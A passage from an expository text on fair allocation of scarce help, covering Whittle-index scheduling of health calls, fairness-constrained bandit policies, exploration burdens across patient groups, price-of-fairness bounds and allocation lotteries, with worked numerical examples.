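In the simplest version, each person is either in a good state, such as listening to health messages, or in a bad one. Four probabilities describe each person: the chance of moving from bad to good and the chance of staying good, each with and without a call. The programme can make k calls a week, and its goal is to keep as many people as possible in the good state for as long as possible.

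Planning for everyone together soon becomes impossible, since 100 people can be in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that treats each person separately. Imagine that somebody pays the programme a subsidy for every week in which it leaves a particular person alone. That person's *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy m at which leaving them alone is as good as calling them:

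W(s) = min {m : Vₘ(s, no call) ≥ Vₘ(s, call)}

Here, s is the person's current state and Vₘ is the best long-run total the programme can expect from that person, including subsidies. Each week the programme calls the k people with the highest indices. With many people, this comes close to the best possible total, provided that raising the subsidy never changes the best choice from leaving someone alone to calling them.

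### Two people and one call

Suppose a programme can call one of two people each week:

| | A, no call | A, call | B, no call | B, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting to listen | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of continuing to listen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, give a formula for what happens in the long run if each person has a fixed chance of a call every week. Let a be a person's overall chance of starting to listen and b their chance of continuing, both averaged over weeks with and without a call. The share of weeks in which they listen, x, must satisfy x = xb + (1 − x)a, so

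x = a / (1 − b + a).

If A gets every call, A listens in 0.6/(1 − 0.9 + 0.6) = 85.7% of weeks. The same formula gives the other results:

| Policy | A listens | B listens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0.667 |
| Always call B | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0.833 |
| Toss a coin each week | 53.8% | 58.3% | 1.122 |
| 80% chance for A, 20% for B | 73.5% | 53.3% | 1.269 |
| Always call A | 85.7% | 50.0% | 1.357 |

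The best policy is to call A every week and never call B, because A's Whittle index is always higher than B's. A's index is 0.83 when A isn't listening and 0.57 when A is. A call raises B's chance of listening next week by 0.1, whether or not B is listening now, and 40% of that gain carries over into each following week. One call therefore adds 0.1/(1 − 0.4) = 0.17 weeks of listening, which is B's index.

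Once the policy is in place, A keeps getting the calls even though A listens far more than B, because the index measures what the next call would add, and A would soon stop listening without calls. Giving B a 20% chance of getting the call each week lowers total listening by 6.5%, because A loses about 12 weeks of listening in every hundred and B gains only about 3.

As with the mothers in India, whether B has lost depends on the baseline. B does as well as with no programme, but listens in 8% fewer of all weeks than under a coin toss. Herlihy and colleagues argue that the people running a programme should be concerned about B anyway, because they control who gets help much more directly than they control the results. Herlihy and colleagues also argue that clinicians may reject a policy that denies some patients any help, and that patients have little reason to take part in a programme that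 will never select them.

### How often people get nothing

Herlihy and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly generated pairs of people like A and B, with one selection a day for a year. In 515 of the pairs, one person's index was higher whatever happened, so the other could never get a turn. Most of the remaining pairs split the turns roughly equally.

In these simulations the programme learned a person's state only by selecting them, so their index could change while they waited. But the programme's estimate of an unselected person's state gradually settles at a fixed value. If their index is still too low for them to be selected at that point, waiting longer doesn't help.

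Starvation is also common in larger groups. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) simulated 100 people over 100 steps and selected the ten with the highest indices at each step. That was enough for everyone to have ten turns, but almost half the people had none. In a second simulation of 1,000 steps, about half the people also had no turns, while 30% had more than 50 each.

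Li and Varakantham warn that neglect can lead to more neglect, because people who go without help may fall into a bad state that a call can do little to get them out of. Suppose a third person, C, starts listening 5% of the time without a call and 10% with one, and continues 60% of the time without a call and 95% with one. C's index while listening is 0.78, which is higher than A's while listening. But once C stops, C's index falls to 0.33, and the programme goes back to calling A every week. On average, C will take 20 weeks to start listening again without a call.

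The Indian programme was so large that no mother received more than one live call, according to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*. A limit of one call each stops a few people from getting all the calls, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a call. The same paper mentions a proposal for maternity wards in Uganda, under which a mother could receive a scarce wireless monitor only once during her stay.

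### Why a promised call is hard to plan for

A programme could promise everyone at least one call every ten weeks. With 100 people and 20 calls a week, it would have twice the calls it needed to keep the promise. The planner might try to build the promise into the index by raising people's scores as their deadlines approach.

Each person's score is calculated separately, but whether they get a call depends on how it compares with everyone else's. If 30 people reach their deadlines in the same week, all 30 have urgent scores and ten still miss out. To prevent this, the programme would have to plan for them together and call some of them earlier. Whittle's method is fast only because it avoids planning for people together. Herlihy and colleagues also considered writing the whole problem as an integer program, but found that the work of setting it up grows exponentially with the number of weeks.

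A simple rota would keep the promise, but it is hard to find the policy with the highest total among all those that keep it.

### A minimum chance of selection

Herlihy and colleagues' policy, ProbFair, promises each person a minimum chance of a call every week instead of a call by a certain date. It gives person i a fixed chance pᵢ, which must lie between a floor ℓ and a ceiling u, and chooses these chances to maximise

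Σᵢ fᵢ(pᵢ), with Σᵢ pᵢ = k,

where fᵢ(pᵢ) is the long-run share of weeks that person i spends in the good state. Each week, a lottery selects exactly k people with the chosen probabilities. Since the chances don't depend on anyone's current state, the planner needs to calculate them only once.

For some people, each increase in the chance of a call does less good than the last, so it makes sense to spread calls among them. For others, each increase does more good than the last. Herlihy and colleagues prove that the best plan gives everyone in this second group, except perhaps one person, either the lowest or the highest chance allowed. So ProbFair can still treat people very unequally, but it never reduces anyone's chance to zero.

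Herlihy and colleagues tested it on a model of patients with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Treatment with a machine that keeps the airway open works well, but an estimated 30–40% of patients don't use it enough. The model counted a night as good if the patient used the machine for at least four hours. Each simulation covered 100 patients over 180 nights, and each night 20 of them received support such as a phone call. Across simulations, the share of patients with especially poor adherence ranged from none to all.

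On average, ProbFair achieved about 80% of the Whittle policy's improvement over giving no support. Its distribution of support was about 60% as far from equal as the Whittle policy's. Both figures stayed fairly stable as the mix of patients changed.

With randomly generated people, Herlihy and colleagues compared ProbFair with several alternatives:

| Policy | Guarantee | Share of Whittle benefit | Distance from equal turns |
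|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | None | 100% | 100% |
| Whittle index with extra weight on bad states | None | 85% | 96% |
| Whittle index with deadlines | One turn every 10 steps | 82% | 53% |
| ProbFair | 10% chance at every step | 81% | 60% |
| Rota | Equal turns | 57% | 0% |

Giving extra weight to people in bad states reduced the benefit by 15% but hardly spread the turns. The simple deadline method in the third row, which reserves some turns for people who haven't yet had one in the current period and fills the rest by index, did slightly better than ProbFair on both measures. Herlihy and colleagues' case for ProbFair therefore rests mainly on their proofs that it can come as close as the planner likes to the best total that fixed chances can achieve. The deadline method has no such guarantee.

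The lottery also guarantees less to the person waiting. With a 20% chance each week, B has an 11% chance of going ten weeks without a call. In the example, a rota that called B every fifth week would prevent this and produce a total of 1.272, slightly more than the lottery. Calling B only in weeks when A was listening, but still 20% of the time on average, would produce 1.276. The lottery's total is lower because it ignores what state people are in, though this usually lowers the total only slightly. When Herlihy and colleagues removed the floor, ProbFair achieved 97% of the Whittle benefit, so the floor caused most of ProbFair's loss in their other experiments.

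### Deadlines, soft fairness and merit

*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) presents a method that guarantees each person a minimum number of turns in every period of a given length. The method follows the Whittle ranking until someone is about to miss a guaranteed turn, then selects that person in place of the lowest-ranked person who would otherwise have been selected. Waiting until the deadline is optimal only under certain conditions, roughly that a call does more good the longer the programme delays it.

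In the simulations, loose promises reduced the benefit only a little, while strict ones reduced it a lot. The strictest promise was two turns for each of 100 people in every 15 steps. That required 200 turns, but the programme had only 150, so no method could have kept the promise to everyone. A programme should check that it has enough turns before making such a promise.

*SoftFair*, another approach by the same researchers, requires only that a person for whom selection would do less good never has a better chance than one for whom it would do more. It doesn't guarantee how often anyone is selected. The chance of selecting person i is proportional to exp(cλᵢ), where λᵢ is how much selecting them would add in the long run and c controls how strongly the lottery favours people with higher λᵢ. Suppose a call would add 0.5 for one person and 0.1 for another. With c = 2, their chances of getting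 a single call are 69% and 31%. With c = 10, they are 98% and 2%, which is still fair by this definition.

Li and Varakantham also tested SoftFair on simulated sleep apnoea patients, where it achieved 93% of the benefit of a policy that ignored fairness. It spread its selections about as widely as if 71 of the 100 patients had shared them equally. But choosing patients at random achieved 79%, so these patients must have responded quite similarly. When people respond similarly, spreading help more evenly reduces the total benefit only slightly.

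Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, object that SoftFair does not guarantee anyone a minimum. They would make each person's chance of being selected proportional to their merit, which they define as the difference between the long-run results of always and never selecting that person. In the two-person example, A's merit is 0.857 − 0.167 = 0.690 and B's is 0.667 − 0.500 = 0.167. B would then get 19% of the calls, almost the same as with the 20% floor.

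Merit here is a person's response, so someone who responds very little gets very few calls. The rule can also fail when several people must be called at once. With two calls and three people whose merits are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first person would need a 160% chance of being called. Sood and colleagues therefore prove their results only for one selection at a time.

A minimum share can hide long gaps, just as equal totals hid the two-month wait in the vaccine example. *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) therefore sets a minimum average and also tracks the time since each arm last produced a reward. It covers ordinary bandits, where the arms don't change by themselves, so its results don't apply directly to people who may stop listening between calls.

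### Evidence from the field

Most of this work on fairness rests on simulations, while the main field evidence comes from SAHELI, which maximises listening. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) noted that nobody had yet shown that the calls SAHELI scheduled changed mothers' health behaviour. Since then, *Beyond Listenership* (2025) has reported that AI-chosen calls improved maternal health behaviours, and Verma and colleagues have described statistically significant improvements in key behaviours and sustained gains in listening.

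These results strengthen the case for the calls, so it matters more who goes without one. Missing a call might be a small loss if calls only led mothers to hear a few more messages, but it could be serious if they affect how mothers look after themselves during pregnancy. An average improvement doesn't show what happened to the mothers whom the system passed over.

The models also assume that the programme knows how each person responds, but in practice it has to estimate this. Suppose its first estimate of B's response is much too low. It then never calls B, even though doing so might raise the total, and so it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

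### Who bears the cost of learning

To discover such mistakes, a programme has to try options that don't look best at the time. This is called *exploration*, and it can harm whoever gets an option that turns out to be worse. *Learning to Call* (2025) describes a field trial in which an algorithm learned what time of day to call Indian mothers with automated messages. A badly timed call is only a small nuisance, and most mothers who answer do so by the third attempt. A wrong dose of a powerful drug can do serious harm.

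Researchers usually judge a learning policy by its total regret, which is how much worse patients do altogether than if they had all received the best option from the start. If the policy learns quickly, its average regret per patient shrinks towards zero. But that average combines early patients, who received untested options, with later ones, who benefited from the early patients' results.

*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) studies performance measures that give more weight to the worst rounds. Suppose each round treats one patient, and one early patient has an expected result of 0.1 while the next nine have 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.82, but the harmonic mean, one such measure, is 0.5. Earlier methods began by trying every option equally often, so early patients were as likely to get the worst option as the best. The paper's method tries low-ranked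 options less often and protects patients by using an option it has already confirmed to be beneficial. In simulations, it outperformed methods that start with equal trials, and its advantage grew as the measure gave more weight to the worst rounds.

### When one group does the exploring

Exploration can also burden one group for the benefit of another. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example with two groups and three options, which could be drugs. Both groups can take a new drug, whose benefit is unknown. The first group can otherwise take a drug with an average benefit of 0.5, and the second can take one with an average benefit of 0.7. The new drug in fact has no benefit, so a patient who tries it loses an average of 0.5 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. To minimise total regret, the planner tests it only on the first group.

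The number of trials needed depends on how close the alternatives are. If results vary from patient to patient with a variance of 1, a group learning by itself over T patients has to try the inferior drug about

(2 / gap²) × ln T

times, where the gap is the difference in average benefit. That is 8 ln T trials for the first group and about 4.1 ln T for the second. If the groups share their results, 8 ln T trials are enough for both.

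| How the groups learn | First group's regret | Second group's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Together, with the lowest total | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Together, with Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Together, with equal regret | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

(All the figures are multiples of ln T.)

When total regret is lowest, the first group does no better than if it had learned alone, while the second gets all its information without having to experiment. Baek and Farias prove a much more general result for problems where each group has a fixed set of options and some options are open to several groups. If one group's best option is worse than every other group's best option, any policy that minimises total regret in the long run leaves that group with no gain from sharing information. The group is disadvantaged in the sense that its best option is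 the worst, but it isn't necessarily poor or discriminated against.

This outcome can arise without anyone deliberately choosing it. A standard method, *upper confidence bound*, scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest score. An option's bonus shrinks each time it is tried and otherwise grows very slowly. Whenever the new drug's score rises above 0.5, the next patient in the first group tries it and the score falls again. The score almost never reaches 0.7, so the second group hardly ever has to try the drug.

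There is no conflict if the new drug turns out to be best for the first group. Its members will then take it anyway, and the second group can learn from their results without making them worse off.

As a remedy, Baek and Farias propose treating the groups as if they were bargaining over the gains from sharing. Each group's gain is how much its regret falls compared with learning alone, and the *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of these gains. A shift in exploration is worthwhile if one group's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. In the example, the second group takes on about a quarter of the trials and total regret rises by 10%. When Baek and Farias simulated this example with 3,000 patients, it rose by only 4.7%.

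The loss varies a lot with how the groups' options overlap. In randomly generated problems with three groups, Nash bargaining typically reduced the total gain from sharing by about 7%. In problems designed to make exploration very unequal, it typically reduced the gain by about 33% with three groups and 52% with 50 groups.

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimises the regret of the group with the most regret, and studies limited periods as well as the very long run. In the drug example, this aim equalises the two groups' regret in the long run, as in the table's last row. It ignores how each group would have fared alone, so it helps the first group more than Nash bargaining does and raises total regret further.

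### Finding the right dose of warfarin

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. They used records of about 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The learning policy had to choose a low, medium or high dose based on facts such as the patient's age, weight and genes. Here is each racial group's regret, roughly the number of avoidable wrong doses divided by the logarithm of the number of patients:

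| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C bears 90% of the regret and gains only 7.6 from sharing, while group B gains 69.2. Nash bargaining more than triples group C's gain and raises total regret by only 1%. But it also more than quadruples group B's regret, so group B's members would have reason to object to the change. They would still do much better than if their group had learned alone.

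Dividing the patients by age gave a less dramatic result. Nash bargaining increased the gain for patients under 70 by 18%, reduced it for older patients by 11%, and lowered the total gain by about 6%. Baek and Farias think there was less to share because the policy used age, but not race, to choose a dose, so patients in different age groups never had identical recorded features.

These figures come from calculations about the very long run, not from a trial in which the policy chose real doses. They also cover only groups, so group C's wrong doses could still go mainly to patients with one unusual genetic variant.

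### When more data makes a minority worse off

In Baek and Farias's main model, sharing data never makes a group worse off in the long run than learning alone, but it can in the short run. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, imagine an app that directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom one, but 5% of the minority can use either.

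The app follows the upper confidence bound method, so it tends to send drivers with a choice over the bridge it has less data on. If it serves everyone, it quickly collects data on the top bridge from the majority and sends drivers with a choice over the bottom one. If it serves only the minority, it collects more data on the bottom bridge and sends drivers with a choice over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps it if the bottom bridge is faster.

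No method can avoid the problem entirely. Raghavan and colleagues make the difference between the bridges so small, 1/√T for T drivers, that the app can't reliably tell which is faster before the last driver has gone. If each bridge is equally likely to be faster, the minority's expected regret grows in proportion to √T under any method. Yet the standard method would have kept that regret below a fixed limit either with the majority present or without it, depending on which bridge was faster, so no method can always match the better of these two results.

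The harm to each driver is tiny, however. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice of bridge, and each loses at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 by taking the wrong one. Baek and Farias also point out that if the difference between the bridges stays fixed as the number of drivers grows, the app eventually learns which is faster and the majority's presence can only help, though drivers who cross before then can still be harmed.

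Raghavan and colleagues found that the harm nearly disappears if people's circumstances are varied enough. In that case the app can use a *greedy* policy, which always chooses whatever currently looks best for each user. Nobody has to accept an option that looks worse for the sake of later users, because the choices made for a wide range of people already produce information about every option. Under this policy, the minority does nearly as well as under any other method, whether that method learns from everyone or from the minority alone.

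This result depends on two conditions. First, people's circumstances must vary at least slightly at random in every respect that the model uses, unlike in the bridge example, where drivers have only two kinds of route. Without enough variety, a greedy policy may never offer a good drug again if the first few patients to receive it happen to do badly. Second, the same facts must predict the same results in both groups. If a minority responds to a drug differently for an unrecorded reason, the majority's data may lead the policy to choose the wrong treatment for them.

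## Guarantees for each person and what they cost

A guarantee is a condition that a policy must meet for every person, even if that lowers the total benefit. It gives each patient a standard to hold the planner to, which an average over a population or a racial group does not provide. Some policies in earlier sections included guarantees. ProbFair kept everyone's chance of a call above a minimum, the five-point limit in homeless services capped each household's loss, and the caps on routing limited how much longer one driver could take than another on the same trip.

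### What a planner can promise

Six guarantees are common when n people share something scarce:

| Guarantee | What each person can count on | What the planner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | A share that they value at no less than 1/n of the whole | How much each person values each share |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody else has a share that they would rather have | Which shares each person prefers |
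| Max-min fairness | The worst-off person does as well as possible | Everyone's results on a common scale |
| Similar treatment | An expected result close to that of anyone similar | How similar any two people are |
| Floor | At least a set share or chance of selection | How many people are eligible |
| Bounded loss | A result no more than a set amount below a baseline | Each person's result under the baseline |

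If the planner hands everything out and nobody envies anybody, everyone also has a proportional share, as long as values add up. Each person likes their own share at least as much as any of the others, so they must value it at 1/n of the whole or more, where n is the number of people. With three people, a proportional share doesn't rule out envy. Someone who values their own share at 40% of the whole and the others at 50% and 10% has more than a third but still envies the person with the 50% share.

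When two people want one indivisible place, the person who misses out gets less than a proportional share and envies the other. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker guarantees. Under *envy-freeness up to one good*, nobody would envy another person if a single item were removed from that person's share. Another guarantee gives each person at least half of their *maximin share*, which is what they could secure by dividing all the items into n piles, one per person, and taking the worst. Neither guarantee helps the person who misses out on the place. Removing the place leaves nothing to envy, and the maximin share is zero because one of the two piles must be empty.

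Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the rule about similar people in 2012 for algorithms that classify people, and En and colleagues applied it to refugees. The gap between two people's expected results, multiplied by the strictness factor γ, may not exceed the distance between them. Somebody has to choose how to measure that distance, and the choice can determine who gets the resource.

Suppose a lottery gives household 1 the place in service A with probability q. Household 1's risk of returning to homelessness is then 0.3 − 0.1q and household 2's is 0.3 + 0.3q, so the gap between them is 0.4q. If the planner measures distance by date of application and both households applied on the same day, the gap must be zero, so q must be 0 and household 2 gets the place. If the planner instead measures distance by the largest difference between the households' risks in either service, the distance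 is 0.3 and q can be as high as 0.75 (with γ = 1).

Suppose the planner also promises that household 1's risk will rise by at most 5 percentage points from the 0.2 it faced under the old policy, which requires q to be at least 0.5. The planner can keep both promises under the second measure of distance, with any q from 0.5 to 0.75, but not under the first. The baseline matters as much as the measure of distance. If the old policy had given the place to household 2, the same limit would have protected household 2 instead, and q could not have exceeded one-sixth.

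### Three people and one divisible unit

Suppose a charity has one unit of a tutor's time to divide among Asha, Ben and Cleo. The whole unit would bring Asha 10 units of benefit, Ben 5 or Cleo 1, and part of it would bring each a proportionate benefit. The plain sum of benefits is highest if Asha gets all the time. Max-min fairness requires equal benefits, so Cleo gets most of the tutor's time.

Between these two objectives lies a family of *α-fair welfare functions*. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, propose that managers choose their objective from this family by setting a single number, α, which measures aversion to inequality. If uᵢ is person i's benefit, the planner maximises

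Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σᵢ log uᵢ when α = 1.

With α = 0 this is the plain sum. With α = 1 it ranks allocations in the same order as Nash welfare, because the sum of the logarithms is highest when the product is highest. As α grows without limit, the best allocation approaches the max-min one. In the tutor's case, a person who would get r units of benefit from the whole unit receives a share proportional to r^((1−α)/α):

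| α | Shares (Asha, Ben, Cleo) | Benefits | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | – |
| 0.5 | 63%, 31%, 6% | 6.25, 1.56, 0.06 | 7.88 | 21% |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.33, 1.67, 0.33 | 5.33 | 47% |
| 2 | 18%, 25%, 57% | 1.79, 1.27, 0.57 | 3.63 | 64% |
| No limit (max-min) | 8%, 15%, 77% | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 | 2.31 | 77% |

The division that maximises Nash welfare does not depend here on how well people respond. If Asha's response doubled, her benefit would double under every division, so the same division would still give the largest product of benefits. The planner gives the most to whoever responds most when α is below 1, and to whoever responds least when α is above 1.

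Since all three want the same thing, the equal split is also the only division that gives everyone a proportional share and leaves nobody envious. Max-min fairness meets neither condition, because Asha gets 8% of the time and would much rather have Cleo's 77%.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses a second version of max-min fairness. It divides each person's benefit by the most that person could get, and makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible. The equal split is max-min fair in this sense, since everyone gets a third of their own maximum. If the planner uses this version because they doubt that a unit of benefit means the same for different people, Cleo's share falls from 77% to 33%.

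A planner can adjust how much each person is protected by raising or lowering a floor. If everyone must get at least a share f of the time and Asha gets the rest, the total is 10(1 − 2f) + 5f + f = 10 − 14f, so a floor of 10% reduces the total by 14%. Promising everyone 0.1 units of benefit instead reduces it by only 10%, because Cleo still needs a tenth of the time but Ben needs only 2%.

### How high the price can go

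Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011, and in the 2012 paper they proved an upper limit on it for every α above zero. They assume that the set of achievable results is bounded and convex, which means that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. They also assume that everyone has the same maximum, so a planner who cared about only one person could do equally well for that person whoever it was. Then, for n people,

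price ≤ 1 − min [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x],

where the minimum is over all x from 1 to n. For Nash welfare this works out as 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, and for max-min fairness as 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| People | Limit under Nash welfare | Limit under max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Cao and colleagues have since lowered the first figure to 6.7% and shown that it can go no lower.

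Bertsimas and colleagues use a computer network to show that losses close to these limits can occur. Suppose two cables run end to end and each can carry one unit of data. One user needs only the first cable, another needs only the second, and a third needs both. The total is highest, at 2, if the third user gets nothing. Under max-min fairness everyone gets half a unit and the total is 1.5, a loss of 25%, which is exactly the limit for three people. With 50 cables, 50 users who each need a different cable and 50 users who each need all of them, maximizing the sum gives a total of 50. Max-min fairness gives just under 2, because each long-distance user takes capacity from every cable.

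For Asha, Ben and Cleo, Nash welfare reduced the total benefit by 47% and max-min fairness reduced it by 77%, far above the limits for three people (18% and 25%). The theorem doesn't cover them because it requires everyone to have the same maximum, and theirs are 10, 5 and 1. If the planner rescales benefits so that everyone's maximum is 1, every way of dividing the whole unit has the same total, so an equal split doesn't reduce it. Rescaling makes sense if the numbers only describe what each person prefers but, as Cao and colleagues point out, not if they measure something comparable between people, such as years of life or money.

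When people's maximums differ, the share of the total lost to fairness is highest if one person's maximum is far larger than everyone else's. For example, if one of ten people gains vastly more than the others from each hour of tutoring, dividing the hours equally loses about 90% of the total possible gain. Cao and colleagues proved that the loss can approach 100% under both kinds of fairness as the number of people grows.

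### Why measured prices are usually lower

When bad weather closes airspace, the American aviation authority rations landing and take-off slots by following the original schedule. Bertsimas and colleagues modelled about 4,000 flights by four airlines on two such days. They counted each airline's benefit as the minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing rule. Benefits in their model cannot be negative, so no airline could lose by this baseline, but some could gain nothing. These are the savings for 13 May 2005:

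| Objective | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 |
| Nash welfare | 893 | 923 | 923 | 1,215 | 3,953 |
| α = 2 | 930 | 945 | 945 | 1,088 | 3,908 |
| Max-min | 968 | 968 | 968 | 968 | 3,870 |

Nash welfare reduced the total by 6.6% and max-min fairness by 8.5%, where the largest possible reductions are 25% and 36%. For four parties, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest α = 2, which makes the largest possible loss to the total roughly equal to the largest possible loss to the worst-off party. On this day, α = 2 reduced the total by 7.6% and brought the worst-off airline within 4% of its max-min result.

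Counting passengers' delays instead of flights' made the loss from fairness larger. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so a minute saved on one of their flights counted for more. Max-min fairness then reduced the total by 31% on one day and 27% on the other. For airlines that differ this much, the loss can be at most about 53%.

The percentage loss from a fairness guarantee also depends on what the planner counts as the total. On 13 May, max-min fairness saved 360 fewer minutes of delay than the plain sum. That is 8.5% of the minutes saved, but less than 1% of the more than 42,000 minutes of delay that remained. The Los Angeles housing study measured its tiny losses as a share of all the people with good outcomes, including the many who would have done well without housing. The losses would have been larger as a share of the benefit from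 housing.

The total benefit lost to fairness comes close to the limit only when some people use far more of the resource than others for each unit of benefit, as the long-distance users do. Airlines of similar size don't differ that much. Cao and colleagues cite research on kidney exchange in which the loss was also small, and on American heart transplants, where Nash welfare reduced the total benefit less than max-min fairness did.

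In large markets, fairness can also reduce the total benefit only slightly. Suppose 100 people need one place each, there are 100 places, and each person's benefit from each place is a random number between 0 and 1. A planner could rule out every pairing worth less than 0.93 and would probably still find everyone a place, since each person would have about seven acceptable places left. Nobody would get less than 0.93, so the total would be at most 7% below the best imaginable. With 10,000 people and places, the cut-off rises to nearly 0.999. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) proves that the share of the total benefit lost to max-min fairness shrinks towards zero as the market grows, for many kinds of random benefit, provided that extremely large values are rare enough.

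Their proof assumes that the benefits are independent and follow the same distribution for everyone, so nobody responds poorly to everything. Cleo does, and so may a patient too ill to gain much from any liver. The small loss in total benefit for airlines or in a random market therefore says little about how large the loss from a guarantee would be where a few people respond far less than the rest.

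### When nobody knows how many will need help

A planner may also have to place supplies before knowing where people will need them. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) describes two villages where storms cut power. In a given week, there is a 40% chance that two houses in village A have no power and a 70% chance that three houses in village B have none. Otherwise, every house in that village has power. A committee has two generators, each enough for one house, and can't move them after a storm.

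| Generators (A, B) | A house's chance in A | A house's chance in B | Houses helped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0% | 67% | 1.40 |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 2, 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Lottery: 80% for (1, 1), 20% for (0, 2) | 40% | 40% | 1.16 |

The chances in the table are for a house that has lost power. The lottery makes these chances equal, which no fixed placement does. It also helps more houses than placing one generator in each village.

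Whole units can make the price almost total. Suppose a health service has one doctor, who can treat one person a day. One village has exactly one patient every day, while another has ten patients on one day in a hundred and none on the rest. If the doctor goes to the first village, patients' chances are 100% there and 0% in the second. In the second village, the doctor would treat someone on only one day in a hundred, but the chances would be 0% and 10%. A planner who allows a gap of at most 10 points must therefore send the doctor to the second village, which lowers the number of people treated by 99%. If outbreaks there are rarer still, the loss is even closer to 100%. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that for whole units the price has no upper limit. (They define it as the best total divided by the fair total, which here is 100.)

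If the planner can split units or draw lots, the fair total is at least the best total multiplied by the allowed gap, so a gap of 10 points guarantees at least a tenth of the best total. Sending the doctor to the first village with probability 18% keeps the gap at 10 points and treats 0.19 people a day on average. But if the planner allows no gap, the best total can again be any number of times larger than the fair total, even with lotteries.

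In some cases this kind of fairness doesn't lower the total. Suppose demand in each village follows an exponential distribution, perhaps with a different average in each. If a village has supply v and average demand m, an extra unit is useful only if demand exceeds v, which has probability e^(−v/m). The village can expect to meet a share 1 − e^(−v/m) of its need. A planner who wants the highest total makes the probability equal across villages, which makes the share equal too. Donahue and Kleinberg found the same for Weibull distributions, and for power laws they proved that the price of fairness stays below a fixed constant.

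### Promising a chance

The lottery for the generators satisfies the guarantee only before the draw. Afterward, one village may have both generators. The limits that Bertsimas and colleagues proved have the same restriction when the resource can't be divided, such as a housing place or a liver. Those limits require the possible results to form a convex set. With indivisible resources, they do so only if the planner can draw lots, and the limits then apply to expected results. The draws tend to even out when the same people come back every week, but someone who needs a liver may get only one draw.

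Schools and medical schools have used lotteries to admit students, and hospitals have used them to ration Covid-19 treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that lotteries should be much more common. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a *claim*, which is a reason why fairness requires that a person have something. If two patients equally need one kidney, they have equal claims, and the patient who doesn't get it still has a claim. Broome thinks a chance of getting the kidney partly satisfies that claim. If equal claims require equal chances, he argues, it would be odd for someone with a slightly weaker claim to get no chance. He therefore favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

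Jain and colleagues add two arguments. The first is that predictions of who has the strongest claim are uncertain, and always picking the highest scores ignores that uncertainty. The second is that many institutions may use the same predictions and so reject the same people. If four employers each pick 25 of the same 100 applicants from the same ranking, all four reject the same 75 people. If each employer instead picks 25 by a separate lottery with equal odds, only about 32 people are rejected by all four.

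Jain and colleagues tested several lotteries on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. When the programme chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those chosen became long-term unemployed. They then gave half the places to the people at highest risk and drew lots for the other half among those ranked just below. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 would be guaranteed a place and the next 250 would compete for the remaining 125. Under this lottery, the share of those chosen who became long-term unemployed fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

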